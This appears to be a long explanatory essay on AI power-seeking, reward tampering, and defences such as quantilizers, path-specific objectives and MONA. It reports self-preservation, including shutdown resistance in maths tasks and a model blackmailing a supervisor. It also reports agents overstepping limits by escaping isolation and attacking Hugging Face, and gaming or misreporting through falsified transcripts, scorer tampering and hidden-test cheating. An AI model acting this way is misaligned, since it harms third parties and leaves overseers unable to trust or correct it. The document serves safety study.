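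Turner and colleagues do not need to assume independent draws. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. For example, a function that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for A, B and C has four versions, and staying on is better under three of them. They prove that, for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, ending up somewhere other than shutdown is better under at least as many versions as shutdown is, provided the agent has at least one other state in which it could remain. The figure of three quarters comes from the symmetry of the small case, and the theorem does not guarantee any particular share.

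An agent that stays on gains what the paper calls power, the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state's power is measured by the reward an optimal agent could expect to collect from there, averaged over many reward functions. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, while a state that lets the agent choose among three end states has a power of 3/4. Attainable utility preservation, the side-effect penalty that Turner also helped develop, uses a similar idea.

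An optimal agent does not always choose the action that leads to more power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem applies to optimal policies in a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks involve hidden information and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold in these cases too, but have not proved it.

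Training a network on a reward does not necessarily make that reward its goal. The network may learn a set of habits without representing the reward function at all. If its training never included a choice about shutdown, its behaviour in that situation depends on how those habits extend to new cases, and a theorem about optimal policies cannot predict that.

Developers do not pick reward functions at random, so "three quarters of reward functions" does not mean a 75% chance that the next system will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say they do not yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

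Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed part of the problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that a system learns some goal consistent with all the rewards it received in training, and then faces a new situation in which it can avoid shutdown. Training fixes how the goal ranks familiar states but not unfamiliar ones, so a counting argument applies to the unfamiliar ones. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the system is likely to avoid shutdown. The result is closer to practice than the original theorem, but it still relies on counting goals, and training might favour the harmless ones.

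### How far a planner would go

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) grants that power helps with many goals, but he thinks the usual arguments do not establish a danger to humanity. They would also have to show that many agents would pursue power, and would pursue it so far that people permanently lost control of their future. He notes that he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

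A defender of the thesis can answer that these scruples are part of what Thorstad wants. A planner that maximises an objective will act on scruples only if the objective includes them and gives them enough weight to outweigh the gains from ignoring them. The dispute then depends on what training puts into a system's objective.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models on that question. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that such models do not read instructions as crudely and literally as the systems in older examples. It is weaker evidence about how they act, because a system can answer an ethical question correctly and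 still act differently in the middle of a long task. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad also distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. He accepts that advanced systems might lack the motivation, but thinks that those who predict a catastrophe have to argue that they do.

His most inventive objection is to the counting. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. In the small case above, adding a Dreamland with nine states in which the agent could stay would make twelve final states, so 75% of reward functions would favour going there. If the counting argument is sound, designers have an easy remedy for power-seeking. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep alike, we can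 infer little from the number of states about what it will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown.

The objection succeeds against a bare count of states, but there is another reason to expect a planner to avoid shutdown. Once switched off, it can no longer affect the things its objective ranks. It can't affect them from Dreamland either, so a planner whose objective concerns factories or hospitals has the same reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland.

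Thorstad also denies that a well-trained agent could easily have had rearranged values. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values favour one of these crimes, but that does not make a crime likely. The comparison is fair where training has covered similar choices. It is less reassuring where training has not, and the first systems able to take control of important institutions would not have faced the choice of whether to do so before.

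### When power-seeking can be predicted

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis by assuming that an agent's basic desires are random. He finds that rational agents of this kind lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and offer more choices later. He finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concludes that the biases he did find give at most weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. The bias towards keeping options open may even count against harming people, since a world without them has fewer agents to interact with.

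Some of the biases that survive are still not harmless. An agent that preserves its desires has a reason to prevent people from correcting them, and an agent that leaves less to chance has a reason to stop people from intervening unpredictably. The risk depends on how strong these biases are, which an argument from random desires cannot establish for a system that people have trained.

Even the preservation of goals is in dispute. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. They may be right about what rationality requires. But a planner that follows the choice rule uses its present objective to score each plan, so a plan that includes giving up that objective will usually score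 badly.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the set of "lotteries" (probability distributions over final outcomes) open to it. He assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's utilities: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between everything. If one option offers every lottery that another offers and others too, such an agent is more likely to choose the larger set. Survival is usually the larger set, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could normally also obtain by doing nothing.

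Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. His proof uses a choice between a "veto" and a "boost". With four outcomes, for example, the veto lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

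| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please needs protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please needs help reaching the one good outcome. We cannot tell which option gives an agent more of the power it would seek without knowing which kind it is.

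The problem disappears as an agent's power approaches absolute. Absolute power would let it bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position would serve any goal better. Suppose a bid for absolute power yields a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while cooperating with people yields u. The agent does better by making the bid only if its chance of success exceeds u. It needs a chance above 90% if cooperation is worth 0.9, but a 21% chance is enough if cooperation is worth 0.2.

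According to Tarsney, the thesis therefore predicts most about systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less about systems in a world where many parties hold power and trying to gain more is risky. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. One agent's power also does not always reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering pizza will all go along with whatever anyone suggests, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

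### Experiments with language models

Because the theory cannot say how often real systems pursue instrumental goals, researchers have begun to look for them in language models.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed language-model agents in a simulated grid world where agents used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack one another. When food was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked in more than 80% of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure, and the share that complied fell from 100% to 33% when a deadly poison zone lay in the way. An agent that gives up its task to stay alive may be imitating the many people and characters in its training text who would do the same, rather than treating survival as a means to another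 goal.

Prompts can change such results greatly. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, gives models written scenarios and checks their replies for behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), Jakub Hoscilowicz added a short text to the end of each prompt that either encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. A 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 showed the behaviour in about 82% of scenarios with the encouraging text and about 3% with the discouraging text.

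The 82% therefore measures what the model will do when someone invites it to, which matters for misuse. The convergence thesis, however, predicts that a planner will find such means without any invitation, and only tests with neutral instructions bear on that directly. The 3% is encouraging, but it comes from written scenarios, where a model describes what it would do without facing the incentives that could arise over many steps of work.

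The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used a more realistic but still simulated set-up. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task.

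The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate filters meant to catch dangerous activity. This is a sensible way to study the model because it shows what the model does when nothing else intervenes. But working filters might have stopped some of these runs, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers would see such an attack. The comparison with Sol also needs care because the figures count completed attacks, and a more skilled model will complete more of them even if it is no more inclined to try.

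The finding supports part of the argument about instrumental goals, because a capable agent used a means that nobody had asked for and that was outside its limits. The finding does not show that the agent was gathering access or resources for later use, which Omohundro and Bostrom predicted much more capable systems would do.

### Goals with a limited scope

Bostrom argues that even a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, might give a planner a use for power and extra resources. Once it has made the paperclips, a planner that maximises expected utility can still raise the probability that it really has made 32 and that they meet the specification. It can count them again, build better measuring instruments and then check the instruments.

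The reply holds only if the planner loses nothing by the extra effort. Suppose the planner puts the chance of a mistake at 1%, and each check halves that chance. The first check lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25, the third by 0.125 and the fourth by 0.0625. If the planner loses the equivalent of 0.1 points with each check, it stops after three, but if it loses nothing, it never stops. Bostrom himself says the acquisition is unlimited only if it has no relevant drawback for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility.

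Designers can therefore limit a planner by penalizing it for using time, energy and computing power, by setting a deadline, or by telling it to stop once it is, say, 99% sure of success. These limits help but leave gaps. The penalty has to cover resources the planner takes from other people, or it can take them without penalty. A one-hour deadline makes resources that arrive next year useless to the planner, but it could still benefit from seizing computing power in the next ten minutes. A planner that accepts any plan with a 99% chance of success has no reason to prefer a harmful plan or to reject one. Short deadlines also don't work for long projects that people want help with, such as developing a drug.

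### Choosing from the better ordinary plans

Another proposal limits the search and leaves the goal as it is. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described it in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer works as follows:

1. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the plans that people would carry out if they had the task, each with its usual frequency.
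2. It ranks these plans by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best fraction q, for example the best 1%.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original frequencies.

The plans that it keeps had a total probability of q, and they now have a total probability of 1. Each has therefore become 1/q times as likely as before, while all the others have dropped to zero. It follows that for any cost that is never negative,

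expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary actions

If ordinary actions have an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 0.1. The bound holds even if the designer does not know what the harm consists of. This is an advantage over a penalty for side effects, which protects only what its measure of change captures.

The designer has to trade safety against performance. Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 is disastrous, and plans' scores follow a bell curve. In the worst case, the disastrous plans have the highest scores.

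| Fraction kept (q) | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Chance of disaster in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 100% |

A maximiser would choose a disastrous plan every time. The quantilizer reduces the chance of disaster to 10%, but that is still far too high if the disaster is a wrecked power grid. The bound keeps the risk low only if disastrous plans are rare enough in the distribution the quantilizer starts from.

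For hard tasks, the bound becomes useless. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, q has to be about one in a million before the quantilizer is likely to find such a plan. The bound on expected harm is then 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, although a guaranteed disaster counts as only 1 on this scale.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If the system chooses each of three successive steps from the best tenth, a particular sequence of steps can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it was among ordinary people. Choosing the whole plan at once avoids this, but then the system cannot re-rank its options as it learns more.

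Defining ordinary behaviour is also difficult. A system that learns the distribution from records may misjudge rare actions. If it estimates that people do something dangerous once in 1,000 times when the true figure is once in a million, its bound on the risk of that action will be 1,000 times too high. An action that is safe when one person takes it may be unsafe when thousands of copies of a system take it on the same day. Ordinary programmers also sometimes write programs that search for the best solution to a problem. If writing such a program is among the best 1% of plans, the quantilizer may build a maximiser that is not subject to the limit on the quantilizer's own search.

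## Interference with the planner's own feedback

Limits on a planner's search or resources assume that its objective is already specified, but many AI systems have to learn what people want from feedback. A person presses a button, a program checks an answer or a sensor reports that a parcel has arrived, and the system receives the result as a number, called the reward. Every step in this process is physical, so an accurate causal model includes the button, the program and the sensor, and predicts how interfering with them would affect the reward.

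A delivery robot could raise its reward by delivering parcels or by holding one parcel all day in front of the sensor that detects deliveries. The second option is reward tampering, which means acting on the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task the reward is meant to measure. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish two types in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*. An agent can change the rule that turns information into reward, for example by editing the program that computes the score, or it can feed false information to the unchanged rule, as the robot does with the sensor.

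### Why data cannot separate the goal from the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward would probably tamper with it. An article about the paper in The Conversation illustrates this with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the camera's picture as its reward. The argument rests on five assumptions:

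1. The agent tries to work out how its actions affect its reward, and it is capable enough to think of two explanations. The reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number that the camera sees.
2. Nothing in the agent's design strongly favours the first explanation. Both fit all the past data, because the camera has always pointed at the box.
3. The agent can test the difference cheaply, for example by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.
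4. The agent runs such a test if the expected gain exceeds the cost.
5. The agent can keep control of what the camera sees, even if people try to stop it.

In the test, the reward matches the number on the sheet of paper, so the agent drops the first explanation and from then on tries to make the camera register a 1. No observation could have refuted the second explanation. Even if the operators respond to the paper by lowering the agent's reward, the low number still arrives through the signal, so the agent learns only that tampering leads to low numbers when people notice it.

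The test can be worth running even if the agent thinks the camera explanation is unlikely. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 1%, and it forgoes one step's reward of 0.6 to prepare the paper. If the camera explanation is right, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on every later step. Over N steps the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × N, which exceeds the 0.6 lost when N is above 150.

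Cohen and his co-authors conclude that the agent would keep using more energy to protect the camera, because something could always damage it, until none was left for people. This depends heavily on the fifth assumption, that the agent could win a contest with people for that energy. The first four assumptions are enough to imply a milder problem, in which the agent stops doing its job and has a reason to hide this from its operators.

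The argument does not apply to every planner. If the objective refers to the number on the box, a perfect planner would see that a piece of paper does not change that number, and it would leave the camera alone. But it is hard to give a system such an objective when it receives only feedback.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

The main objection is that training a system on a reward need not make that reward its goal, a point that also limits the theorem about staying on. Alex Turner, who co-wrote the theorem, made this case in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training may give a delivery robot the goal of delivering parcels, or just a habit of heading for front doors. If the robot never tampered with its feedback during training, then training never reinforced that behavior. The robot might even be able to predict that it could fool the sensor, yet have no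 goal that would lead it to do so, just as a person can know that a drug would bring pleasure and decide not to take it.

Some experiments support the objection. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers to their work on reward, reports that what reinforcement learning teaches depends heavily on what a model already tends to try. In early versions of one of their tests, the model hardly ever tried to cheat, so even ordinary training produced an honest policy. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and found cheating harder to teach than expected. Qwen models learned it very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for exploits. Fine-tuning made OpenAI's GPT-OSS models much more likely to carry cheating over from one problem to another.

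A capable planner could still tamper with its scorer without ever having done so before. If training has given it a goal close to "get a passing score", it can work out from its world model that changing the scorer would achieve this. Training on many different tasks may well encourage such a goal, because the score is what the tasks have in common. If the system does happen to tamper in a way that raises its score, training reinforces that behavior like any other that scores well. A system trained on reward may or may not come to pursue reward, and developers can't tell which from the training method alone.

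### How the horizon changes the choice

Even a planner that aims at reward has no reason to tamper if the benefit comes too late for the planner to count it. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.9 per step. Tampering earns nothing for 10 steps, while the planner prepares, and then 1 per step.

| Horizon in steps | Total from honest work | Total from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 45 | 40 |
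| 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 180 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 |

Over T steps, honest work brings 0.9T and tampering brings T − 10. Tampering wins when T − 10 > 0.9T, which means T > 100. In general, if preparation takes k steps and honest work pays h a step, tampering wins when

T > k / (1 − h)

If honest work earned a reward of 0.99 per step, the planner would have to look more than 1,000 steps ahead before tampering earned a higher total reward. If the task were impossible and honest work earned nothing, looking 11 steps ahead would be enough. The incentive to tamper is therefore strongest on tasks that the planner cannot do.

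The risk of getting caught also matters. Suppose people may notice the preparations and permanently cut the reward to zero. If the chance of this is 5%, tampering yields more reward only beyond 190 steps. At 10%, it never does. But the risk deters the planner only if it expects people to notice, and a better planner can look for a plan that people are less likely to notice.

### Reward hacking in current models

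In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the broader term "reward hacking" for any behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. They divide it into two kinds. A single-step hack needs only one action, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. It is usually harder to detect, partly because an early step can undermine the check on a later one.

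According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, current AI models cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, for example by searching for hidden test cases. A success rate that includes these runs overstates how often the models succeed without cheating.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only one specified weakness per task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. It ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. Some agents got around the isolation, and hundreds then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

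The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

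Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, an unintended flaw that ExploitGym's developers estimate affects 30–40% of the tasks. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for a way to fool the scorer. Some tried to swap the target for an easier one, some to falsify their transcripts, and others to interfere with the scoring.

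According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and the agents seemed to be looking mainly for records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. An earlier report in Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report also mentions solutions among what the agents expected to find there. METR's explanation fits the transcripts better, since the agents already had a way to compute the flags and many were confident that their own tasks had no proper solution.

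The agents were trying to fool a scorer that they believed would check their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had computed. The agents' mistaken model of their own feedback made them more dangerous, because they attacked another company to learn about the check.

Their behaviour resembles the paper-and-camera argument only in that they had competing ideas about what would earn a passing score and ran experiments to find out. Some set up scripts to report on the scoring process after their own run had ended. One agent considered more ambitious tampering but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% of failing the task.

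Several agents also risked failing their own tasks, or did fail them, to get information that could help only the others. An agent that simply maximised its own reward would not do this. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers" and believed that research into cheating would be useful to the group.

The isolation failed, but METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, so they were not simply confused about what was real or allowed. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined in anyway. The LessWrong forum page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious.

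METR's evidence has limits. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The agents had also successfully falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small tests of the technique.

### Planning or learned tactics?

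A more sceptical reading is that the agents mostly repeated tactics they had learned in training, and OpenAI's report gives this some support. In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and these grew into a first message board. OpenAI trained the internal research model while this board existed. If swapping tips helped agents earn reward, training would have strengthened the habit. One OpenAI researcher also told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

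METR could not settle the question because its agreement with OpenAI excluded examining how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced such behaviour.

Habit alone is unlikely to explain the incident. OpenAI wiped the earlier messages on 6 July, and two days later the agents found a different way to leave messages. They also planned around a scorer they had read about but never encountered. The agents may have learned in training to look for cheats and for other agents, then applied that tendency to a new situation by planning.

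What developers should do depends on whether the agents were repeating habits or planning. If they were repeating habits, removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding success achieved by forbidden means would help. A planner that works out new ways to tamper could get around those fixes, so its designers would have to change what it gains by tampering.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

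One way to do this is to change what the planner predicts. An ordinary reward maximiser looks for the plan that leads to the highest future reward readings. The planner could instead predict what each plan would do to the world and score the result with its current reward function.

Suppose the present function returns 0.9 for each step of honest work and 0 for a step without work, and the planner could spend ten steps rewriting it to always return 1. If the planner judges plans by future readings, rewriting gives a higher total than honest work over more than 100 steps, as before. If it uses the present function instead, a future in which it does no work is worth nothing, so it prefers honest work at any horizon.

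A planner that scores predicted futures with its current reward function gains nothing by changing that function, but it can still gain by feeding the function false information. If the function scores camera images, for example, a piece of paper showing the desired scene still gets a high score when held in front of the camera. To prevent this, the function has to score the planner's best estimate of the state of the world instead of the image. Everitt and colleagues show that a combination of design principles can remove the incentive for both types of tampering. The approach requires a reward function that a computer can apply to predicted futures, which is hard to provide when the reward comes from a person's judgement. If the function is wrong, the planner may also have a reason to stop people from correcting it, because it scores the correction by the same function.

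### Influence diagrams and path-specific objectives

Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram shows the agent's decisions, the reward and the other variables that matter, with arrows for what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. This requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the variable to the reward. For an agent whose reward is a reviewer's rating, a diagram might contain two paths:

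decision → quality of the work → rating

decision → reviewer's standards → rating

The second path is a risk because it lets the agent raise its rating by lowering the reviewer's standards. If the diagram is accurate, a designer can use it to look for such paths before building anything.

A path-specific objective, which Sebastian Farquhar and others developed in 2022, counts only the effects an action has through approved causal paths. Suppose better work would raise a reviewer's rating by 2 points, while flattery would raise it by 3 by lowering the reviewer's standards. An ordinary planner chooses flattery. With a path-specific objective, the designer calculates the rating the work would have received if the reviewer's standards had not changed. Better work still raises that rating by 2 points but flattery doesn't raise it, so the planner no longer prefers flattery.

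The designer has to know which path to exclude and how the reviewer's standards would have developed without the agent. The method also gives the agent no incentive to either change or protect those standards, so the agent may still change them as a side effect of other actions.

### Boxed myopic agents

Another approach shortens the agent's planning horizon. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealised agent called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

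The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. In terms of the horizon example, the designer ends every episode before tampering through the outside world can increase that reward. The agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode is over. It therefore has no incentive to gain power outside the room, even if it could predict exactly how to do so.

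During some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions and the agent learns by watching. The agent asks for the mentor less often as it has less to learn. The researchers prove that it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better. For example, it could propose new cancer research to an operator who judges the proposals.

BoMAI is a theoretical design that nobody could run, because it would have to simulate the entire world under many hypotheses. Its safety guarantee is also "asymptotic", meaning that it applies only after the agent has learned enough. The agent can still gain by influencing the operator inside the room, for instance with a research proposal that sounds better than it is.

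### MONA: training one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It applies a similar idea to systems that people can actually train. Farquhar and colleagues start from the usual rule in reinforcement learning, in which training favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval of this step

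The overseer, who may be a person or a model trained to imitate people's judgements, estimates how useful each step will be later. The agent can learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In the horizon example, the first step of tampering earns no reward and a step of honest work earns 0.9. The agent starts to tamper only if the overseer's approval is more than 0.9 higher for tampering than for honest work. The overseer can prevent this by seeing no particular benefit in the step, even without recognising it as tampering. Farquhar and colleagues use an influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

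They tested the method in three environments, each with a multi-step hack that ordinary training discovers.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Hack learned with ordinary training | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write good tests for a program, then write the program | Writes correct but trivial tests, which a bad program can pass | Lower measured score, but better programs |
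| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the new text | Hints at nationality through the tone of the text | Decisions do not depend on nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole on a small grid | Blocks a camera with a box, then collects the reward twice | Pushes in one box and leaves the camera alone |

The first two environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps each. In the loan data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the score fell sharply. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected any. With MONA, the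 model did about as well as it could without the forbidden information.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied the training horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. Hacking became more likely as the horizon grew, as the arithmetic above suggests. When they made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.

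The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In one version of the loan test, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the outcome of a decision by a fixed copy of the model. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, this time to the copy. Basing approval on a very accurate simulation of the future would cause the same problem, because the agent could again earn approval for a plan that leads to good ratings in a way no person understands.

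These tests are deliberately simple. For the programming test, the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming test, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. A model may also have a tendency to hack that it learned elsewhere, although in one grid-world experiment MONA removed such a tendency from an agent that already had it.

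### What MONA costs

MONA prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn. The loss is small where people can judge each step well and large where the value of a step becomes clear only through results, as in much scientific research. In January 2025, 18 months before the Hugging Face incident, the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they considered the risks still limited. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first.

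The downside also depends on how good the overseer is. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) rechecked the data that the original researchers released for a version with a neural network, but did not fully repeat the training. Heath confirmed that ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to none. With MONA, the agent did what it should in 99.9% of cases.

Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task properly in only 11.9% of cases. Heath's training runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random starting point. An agent with so little skill has few opportunities to hack, so longer training might have made it competent without hacking, or might have brought the hacking back.

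## Planning around the people who supervise it

A planner whose world model includes its supervisors can predict when they will check its work, what would make them suspicious and what they would do next. It can also treat their beliefs, their tests and their power to switch it off as variables that its plans can change. Since staying in operation helps with most goals, a plan that keeps supervisors from intervening may score higher than one that does not.

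Supervision works through a chain of causes:

what the system does → what supervisors see → what they decide → whether the decision takes effect

An AI system can change what its supervisors see through concealment, for example by deleting a log or behaving well only while someone is watching. It can change what they decide through manipulation, using threats, flattery or false arguments. It can also resist shutdown, which stops their decision from taking effect, as when an agent disables the script that would turn it off. Each of these needs its own safeguard. Records that the system can't edit make concealment harder but don't protect against flattery, and a switch outside the system's reach doesn't help if the system has persuaded its supervisors not to press it.

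### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it called agentic misalignment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known scenario. Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

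The threat was both manipulation and resistance to shutdown, and nobody had asked the model to make it. But the researchers had designed the scenario to force the conflict. They made the affair obvious and left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown. The result shows that a model can find and carry out such a plan, but it is weak evidence of how often one would do so in an ordinary office.

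Many studies have this weakness. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to measure, whether they covered all of it, and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. None scored high on the last point. They judged the evidence for both self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. Their review covered only systems available up to mid-2025.

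### Working on after a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, used a simpler test. They gave 13 models a list of maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, the models saw a message that the next use of the command would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

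An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting any response other than immediately running the command as non-compliance, even a quick look at a file.

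| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

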